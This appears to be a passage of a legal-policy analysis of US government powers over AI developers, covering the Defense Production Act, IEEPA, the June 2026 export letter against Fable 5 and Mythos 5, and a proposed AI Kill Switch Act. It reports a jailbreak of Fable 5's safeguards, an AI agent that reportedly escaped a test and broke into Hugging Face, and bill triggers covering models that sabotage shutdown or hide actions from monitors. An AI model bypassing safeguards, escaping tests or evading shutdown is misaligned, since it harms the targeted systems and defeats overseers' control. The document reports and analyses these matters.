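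Apple also argued that writing code is speech, which the First Amendment bars the government from compelling. The courts never decided this. An AI company could make a similar argument about training, because developers arguably make editorial choices when they decide what a model will say and what it will decline to do, as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. On this view, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would compel Anthropic to express values it rejects. Lee and colleagues likewise suggest that a model's trained values may be expressive choices.

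The main support is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a social media company can engage in protected expression when it decides which posts to show and how to arrange them. A developer might argue that it shapes its model's answers more directly than a platform shapes a feed of other people's posts.

The government could reply that a model's answers may not reflect its developer's opinions, because developers can't foresee most of what a model will write. In the same case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about content to an AI model. The military would also be using Claude as a tool, often on classified systems, where the public wouldn't read its output or mistake it for Anthropic's opinion. And the government can sometimes compel conduct that has a side effect on speech.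 In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required universities to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal funding, even though law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members.

The speech argument is stronger against retraining than against the other two demands. A contract clause about permitted uses looks more like ordinary business conduct, and copying a file doesn't require a company to express anything. Even if training is speech, the government could try to justify compelling it by showing that it serves a vital interest and that no less restrictive option would work. A department with several other willing suppliers would struggle to show that it had no such option.

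Anthropic's victory in August 2026 does not settle the question. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the government's argument that no speech was at issue, but the speech it protected was Anthropic's statements, in public and to officials, about its two red lines and the reasons for them. The court did not rule on the company's claims that the government had discriminated against the content and viewpoint of its speech, or on whether training a model is expression.

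### A copy of the weights

If the government took a model's weights, it could run the model without the company's continuing consent, provided it had the compute and staff. The Defense Production Act's allocation power covers only materials, services and facilities, so the government would first have to classify the weights as one of these.

Facilities are the least promising category for obtaining a model. The Act defines them mainly as buildings and other structures, which would include a data centre but not the files on its servers. Services include work that goes into developing or using important technology. That could cover running a model for the military or training one, but the company can do both without handing over the weights.

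The government's best option is to treat a model as a material. The definition of materials covers products, components and "items of supply", along with technical information ancillary to their use. Officials could argue that a trained model is a product, and that its weights are either the product itself or the technical information that makes it work. Anthropic's practice gives this argument some support, because its role in deploying Claude on military systems was to provide the model to the department or a prime contractor. It therefore could not claim that models never left its own servers. It could still argue that it had supplied a model for limited use, not files the customer was free to copy, study or modify.

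A more basic difficulty is that allocation developed to divide up scarce goods such as copper, where whatever the military takes is unavailable to everyone else. A company whose weights are copied still has them and loses only exclusivity. The government would want ownership, or something close to it, and Congress let the Act's separate power to requisition property expire in 1953. A court might well refuse to read that power back into the word "allocate".

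Even if a court found that the government had authority to force the transfer, the government would probably have to pay the company, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value comes from keeping it from others, so disclosing it or letting competitors use it can destroy the owner's property even though the owner still has the data.

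The result depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed them confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978, the law told companies in advance how the agency could use their data, so those that submitted it anyway had no such claim. Closely guarded weights would probably qualify as a trade secret, but published weights would not.

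*Monsanto* helps AI companies seek compensation more than it helps them keep their weights, because the Court held that an owner generally can't block an otherwise lawful taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. The decision also suggests that the government could obtain weights by announcing in advance that any company seeking a particular permit or benefit must deposit a copy. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that selling raisins was not a special government benefit that officials could make conditional on surrendering part of the crop. The same reasoning might protect a company that only wanted to sell an ordinary AI service.

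Nobody knows what the compensation would be, because there is no regular market in the weights of leading models. If the government kept its copy secret and used it only for military work, the company's loss might be similar to an unpaid licence fee. If the copy leaked, the company could lose much of its business. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026, which gives some idea of how large a claim might become.

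Another law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission. It also covers contractors working for the government with its authorization. The owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but can't get an injunction to stop the use. If the military already had a copy of an Anthropic model, this law could prevent Anthropic from using a patent or copyright to stop the military from running it.

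Section 1498 would not help the military obtain a copy of a model's weights, because it does not require anyone to hand over a file. It also does not cover trade secrets, which are probably the most important protection for unpublished weights. Copyright may not apply to weights at all, since an automated training process sets the numbers.

### Why an untested threat can work

The government can benefit from these doubts without resolving them. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, not to win in court. Baker made the same point about the DPA in general five years earlier. He thought the Biden administration got much of what it wanted from vaccine makers through consultation and priority orders, while the broader allocation power remained available.

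A company that defies an order and loses in court may face criminal penalties, while officials who lose usually lose only the order. According to Rozenshtein, Bullock therefore expected that Anthropic, if it received an order, would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do this within days, but in the meantime the company would have to start the work or risk prosecution.

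Past cases offer little guidance because most of the important litigation over the Act dates from the 1950s. Baker lists six likely challenges to new uses of it, including claims under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments and an argument that parts of the Act have lapsed through disuse. American courts rarely accept that last argument. With so few precedents, a company's lawyers can't promise a win, and some companies will settle for that reason alone.

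Anthropic refused two days after the meeting, and the government cut it off instead of compelling it to work. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, so their agreement is not evidence that the DPA threat succeeded. The government has not explained why it dropped the threat. Officials may have doubted their legal case, or decided that an unwilling supplier was less useful than a willing competitor.

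In March 2026, the judge hearing Anthropic's lawsuit issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures against the company but left the government free to take any lawful action that had been available to it on February 27 (Lin, 2026). That would include an order under the Defense Production Act, if the Act authorizes one.

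## What can a US president block under emergency sanctions law?

While the Defense Production Act concerns what American companies make and whom they supply first, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) concerns dealings with foreigners. IEEPA underlies most US economic sanctions and is the emergency law presidents use most. In a count that Bullock and colleagues cited in 2024, it was the only or main authority for 65 of the 71 emergencies presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act.

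### From a threat to an order

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter requires the president to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and to declare a national emergency over it. The president can use these powers only to deal with that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. The president must immediately send Congress a report that explains the threat and names any countries being acted against, and must report again at least every six months.

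Once he has declared the emergency, the president has nine powers, including the powers to investigate, regulate, compel and prohibit. They cover almost any dealing in property, including buying, holding, using, transferring and exporting it. But a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property, and either the property or the person dealing in it must be under US jurisdiction. The president can also make anyone involved hand over records and answer questions under oath.

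The penalties for violating an IEEPA order are much heavier than those under the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $250,000 (a figure that regulators adjust for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that follows an order in good faith is protected from lawsuits over it.

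A president may not need to declare a new emergency to act against a foreign AI company, because two existing emergencies are broad enough to cover many cases. One, declared in 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity directed from abroad, and President Trump continued it in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The other, declared in 2019, concerns foreign technology in American networks. If a foreign hacking group rented American servers to run a model that finds software flaws, for example, the president could sanction the group under the 2015 emergency, and every US cloud company would have to stop serving it.

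### Freezing property and taking title

Blocking property means freezing it. The owner keeps legal title, but nobody can sell, move, use or otherwise deal in the property without a government licence. The government could freeze a foreign company's bank account, its processors in a Virginia data centre and its contract with an American cloud provider. But a freeze doesn't entitle the government to run the processors itself.

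To use blocked property or sell it for the country's benefit, the government would need to take title to it, which lawyers call vesting. Section 1702(a)(1)(C) allows this only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only against the property of foreign people, organizations or countries that the president determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power against Iraqi state property in March 2003, through an executive order that the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lists under the section.

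In a war, vesting could therefore give the government working data centres, if enemy companies owned any in the United States. It is unclear whether a cyberattack would trigger the power, because the section doesn't define "attack".

The verb "compel" gives the president a power between blocking property and confiscating it. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks transfer frozen Iranian assets as part of the deal that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. A president might similarly try to force a foreign company to transfer its US servers to another owner. He would have more trouble using "compel" to transfer them to the government permanently, because that reading would make the wartime conditions on confiscation almost pointless.

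### Chips and cloud customers

The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop chip sales, because it allows him or her to prohibit exports in which a foreign buyer has an interest. Presidents used IEEPA to keep export controls in force from 2001 to 2018, after the older export law had lapsed. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials can now restrict chip exports without a declared emergency. The president can still use IEEPA to go further against a particular buyer, because sanctions can cut a company off from payments and services as well as from listed products.

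A foreign AI developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them through a cloud service. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so there is a precedent for using IEEPA against a cloud customer. The practical difficulty is identifying the customer.

In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal three years later, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rules would also have required companies to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks, and to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train an advanced model capable of aiding malicious cyber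 activity.

The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. The duty to report AI training also came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's March 2026 notice still listed the 2021 order on identity checks among the measures under the cyber emergency, so the government could still finalize those checks. IEEPA's power to demand records could also support a new reporting duty.

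In November 2026 the Commerce Department used export law instead to restrict access to rented chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information to show that it complies, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation.

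WilmerHale questions whether the department has the authority to do all of this. The department had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The House passed that bill in January, but it has not become law. IEEPA would arguably be a firmer basis for stopping a foreign customer from renting compute, because it covers transactions even if nothing is exported. It would also apply to data centres inside the United States, which the new licence requirement for chips sent abroad does not appear to cover.

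### Foreign AI in American networks

President Trump declared the 2019 emergency in Executive Order 13873, which targets information and communications technology from companies that foreign adversaries own, control or can direct. The order gave the commerce secretary 150 days to write rules, Inside Defense reported at the time. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the resulting rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

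The order remains in force. In May, Trump (2026) told Congress in *House Document 119-156* that he was continuing the emergency because some foreign technology transactions could have "potentially catastrophic effects". A chatbot run by a Chinese company fits the order's description well. The Commerce Department could try to bar American businesses from buying access to it, or app stores from distributing it.

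An order of this kind would work best against an app that depends on its developer's servers, and would do little about Chinese model weights that Americans have already downloaded. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the order was designed for technology coming into the country, so it would be an awkward basis for stopping foreigners from using American models such as Claude.

### Are models "informational materials"?

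IEEPA doesn't let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover materials in any format or medium. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds.

In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner, but federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia suspended the restrictions. Both found that the restrictions probably violated IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because people used TikTok to share videos and other such materials across borders. In 2024 Congress passed a law against TikTok that didn't depend on IEEPA, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

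A chatbot's answers seem to be informational materials too, since they consist of text, images and code. But Treasury's sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, and a chatbot generates its answers after the user asks a question. On that reading, a president could stop an American company from answering foreigners' questions but not from selling them a finished book of the same answers. The statute doesn't limit the exemption to existing materials, so a court might reject this distinction.

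Model weights might qualify for the exemption because they exist before anyone sends them abroad, and a file of numbers could count as information in a digital format. But people can't read or watch weights as they would a book or film. Bullock and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the exemption covers sending weights overseas. They also note that weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than other software, because weights give instructions to a computer and communicate nothing to a human reader.

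The exemption also does not cover some exports that the government already controls for national security reasons. This exception might once have applied to advanced model weights, because the Biden administration created an export control for them in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce the control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Its removal may have made IEEPA harder to use against weights.

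A court could soon consider these questions. In June 2026 the company Legion Legaltech sued over the export-control letter that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arguing that the models are informational materials. But the letter relied on export law, so the court could decide the case without interpreting the Berman Amendment.

### The tariff decision

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits as emergencies. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs.

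All six justices in the majority agreed that tariffs are taxes, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that none of IEEPA's nine verbs refers to raising revenue. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, added that the same clause of IEEPA lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax. If "regulate" included taxing, part of IEEPA would be unconstitutional.

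Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. The doctrine requires a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years, and the three justices took this as a sign that the law did not grant that power. They also pointed to the stakes, since the government claimed the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. They refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergency laws.

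The other three justices in the majority thought the doctrine unnecessary because the text was clear enough. The main dissent argued that it shouldn't apply in foreign affairs. So no majority supported using the doctrine to limit IEEPA, and even Roberts left open how it might apply to foreign affairs powers other than tariffs.

The decision leaves intact most of the powers a president might use against AI companies under IEEPA. The majority cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the Act allows, and declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A president can still freeze a foreign AI developer's assets or forbid American companies to sell it computing power, but can't use the Act to put a tariff on imported chips. A fee on foreigners' use of American models would probably fail for the same reason if its purpose was to raise revenue.

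It is harder to predict how courts would rule on more ambitious uses of IEEPA. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the act could support a partial licensing system, in which American developers would have to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. Such licensing is regulation in the ordinary sense, so the majority's argument about taxes wouldn't rule it out. But a challenger could argue that Congress never clearly authorized the president to license a whole industry's foreign sales, and at least three justices might be receptive.

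### The limit at the border

The president can't use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to make a purely domestic company work for the state. The act lets the president compel dealings only in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and only to address a threat from abroad. It wouldn't cover an order for Anthropic to run Claude for the US military, because the company, the model and the customer are all American.

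The government might argue that foreign investors in an AI company supply the foreign interest that IEEPA requires, and the statute's phrase "any interest" is broad. But a shareholder normally owns shares, not the company's servers or model weights, so this argument would more easily justify freezing a foreign investor's stake than directing the company's engineers. If a minority foreign shareholding were enough, the president could use IEEPA to run much of American business, and a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before allowing that.

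An American AI company is still vulnerable through its foreign business. The president could forbid it to serve customers in a particular country, subject to the Berman Amendment, or to accept money from a particular investor. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad might agree to work for the government to avoid such an order, even though IEEPA gives the president no power to demand the work.

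## Can the US government switch off a model that is already in use?

In practice, the government can. On June 12, 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for every user in the world in less than five hours. The department used export law, so the president did not have to declare an emergency or invoke IEEPA. But it is doubtful whether export law covers people who only use a model over the internet, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

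### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like attempts at hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the safeguards mattered because Anthropic had described Fable 5 as about as capable as Mythos Preview, an April model the company considered too good at finding software flaws for general release.

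Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026) reports that he did cite a general risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models.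 Fortune (2026) reported that both models were offline by 10 p.m.

US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the export regulations, so most Americans could legally have kept using the models. Anthropic cut them off anyway because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows a user's approximate location, not their nationality, so blocking foreign addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States, whom the order also covered. In many cases Anthropic doesn't deal with the user directly, since a business that buys access may have foreign employees or build the model into a product for its own customers.

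Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access. So did the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

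On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, probably because officials could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public.

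Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal law, however, requires a developer to get a model approved before releasing it.

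Anthropic made several promises in return. According to Baran, Lutnick's letter cites agreements to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's own, more specific list includes expanded early access for officials to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also includes staff to help with the tests and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.

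The government thus used its power to stop exports to obtain some compute and a look at future models, although export law gives it no general power to demand either from a developer. It is hard to say how much the order changed, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

### What did the jailbreak show?

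David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, he claimed that the administration then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

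Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. By June 30, Anthropic had studied the Amazon report with the government, and it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. But every other model Anthropic tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

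If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any ability the Amazon researchers had shown it to have. The officials may instead have worried about Fable 5's safeguards, which were all that kept the public from using a model with Mythos-level hacking skills. Someone had got past some of them within days of its release, and a technique that produced something harmless in one test might have produced something worse in another. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it expected people to find some eventually.

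The published evidence on this particular technique favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic. The Commerce Department has not released its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, head of its Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from that centre later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is harder to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

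In its two posts, Anthropic does not respond to Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to act. The company eventually trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### The legal basis for the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technical information as well as physical goods, so emailing a controlled design abroad can be an export.

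Normally the bureau publishes a rule that lists a type of item and the countries for which exporters need a licence. An "is informed" letter is private and takes effect at once, without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often precede a public rule. The June letter was much broader, because it applied to foreigners of every nationality and to models that had faced no export restrictions.

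Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)) authorizes interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A leading AI model plausibly fits that description, but the same section sets out a process for identifying such technology. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps in section 4817(b)(2)(B) and, if not, why it thought it could skip them. They set a deadline of June 26 for an answer.

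The other provision is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. In a memo published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the firm found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Such a requirement would cover people with no link to military intelligence, such as an ordinary programmer in Toronto. The government might argue that only a worldwide rule would work, because a Russian intelligence officer can pose as one of these people.

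The government also needed to cover foreigners already in the United States, which export law does through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in California counts as exporting it to India. The rule applies only if there is a "release", and it is not obvious that Anthropic releases a model's technology to someone when the model answers their questions.

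### Weights, outputs and access

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest part to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on the weights would mostly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who can access the files, and might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

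The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of model weights, but the department could not rely on it because the Trump administration was not enforcing the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's essay points out that this left the department without a ready-made category for the models. Even the Diffusion Rule controlled only a model's weights, and Mayer Brown says the letter would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

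Outputs are different because the user does receive them. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner instructions for building one, that answer might count as an export. But the vast majority of answers have nothing to do with controlled items, so this theory doesn't cover them. It would support a rule against providing particular kinds of information, and Anthropic was already using classifiers to try to block many of those. The government could defend a total ban by arguing that the classifiers were too weak, which would raise the dispute about the jailbreak again. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not particular outputs.

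To justify the order as written, the government probably needs to show that access is itself an export. Its past statements make this difficult. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that seeing an item briefly does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that merely having potential access to technology doesn't either. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software in the cloud is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that all three were still on the bureau's website.

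The government's best reply would be that access gives away the technology a little at a time, through distillation. A developer can send another company's model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, but the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a release either. Distillation also takes a very large number of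 queries, so it would better justify a limit on bulk use than a ban on a single question from a foreign student.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, addresses the same gap. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that the department does not already have this power. The bill is useful but not decisive evidence, since lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

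Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate, but it complied on the evening of June 12 and never challenged it in court, so the weaknesses in the legal case did not help its customers.

### A customer's lawsuit and a rival's limited launch

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, relies on Anthropic's models for the drafting and case-management software it makes for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order struck down, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

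Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case appears to have followed. Legion had asked the court to cancel an order that no longer applies, so the government could argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce has expressly kept the option to reimpose the controls. If the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the letter was lawful, Commerce can send a similar one to another developer.

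The government may be able to restrict a model without sending an order. On June 26, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities in advance and limited the launch at their request. The company called the limited launch a short-term step towards wider availability, and Axios reported that OpenAI had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

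Officials did not have to threaten OpenAI publicly, because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made this connection himself in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer share its model before release, since the framework for doing so, under a June executive order, is voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not take part.

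Mayer Brown suggests a less improvised approach. Once the government knows which technical features concern it, the bureau could publish a control in a temporary category that export law reserves for new technology. Other developers could then check whether it covered their models before releasing them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit shutdown power. Lieu was one of the four House members who questioned the June letter. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, cites that breach and says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against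 Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The sponsor's July 13 draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others as an online service or in a similar way, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The draft would probably not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights for others to download, even though its model would be much harder to recall.

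Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, or suspend particular accounts. The homeland security secretary could order a company to use these abilities after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
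- the system concealed its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- the company lost control of the system, meaning that it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would act through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. The bill would let them stop the model, but not use it or take its weights.

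It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to either incident its sponsors cite. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 did roughly what a person testing it asked it to do. A lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but this stretches a definition written for systems that escape human control. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began during one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved a model it had not yet released. The government could argue that the incident was no longer structured testing once the agent attacked another company's computers, but it would still have trouble showing that an unreleased model was a service offered to customers.

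A company that violated the Act could face civil fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Defying an order for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, could cost $360 million. That would be 72 percent of annual revenue from the system for a company that just met the $500 million threshold, but a modest expense for Anthropic, whose latest valuation in June topped $900 billion. The draft contains no criminal penalties, which Lutnick had threatened under export law.

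The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. These are clearer rights than Anthropic had in June. But the draft sets no time limit on a shutdown and does not say what a company must do to end one, two of the things Lieu and his colleagues had asked Lutnick to explain.

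### Would a kill switch be a backdoor?

*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would be a deliberate weakness for hackers to exploit. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device from the National Security Agency that let the government read people's communications, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The article acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip threatened the secrecy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. As banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them.

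However, the bill does not require companies to give the government its own switch. Officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. In June, Anthropic turned off two models in an evening, although it had no legal duty to maintain a kill switch. Any company that hosts its own model needs some way to do this. The added risk would therefore depend on what the department's rules required. Requiring only that companies be able to stop the service might add little risk, but requiring detailed controls over individual users and functions would give hackers or disloyal employees more to attack.

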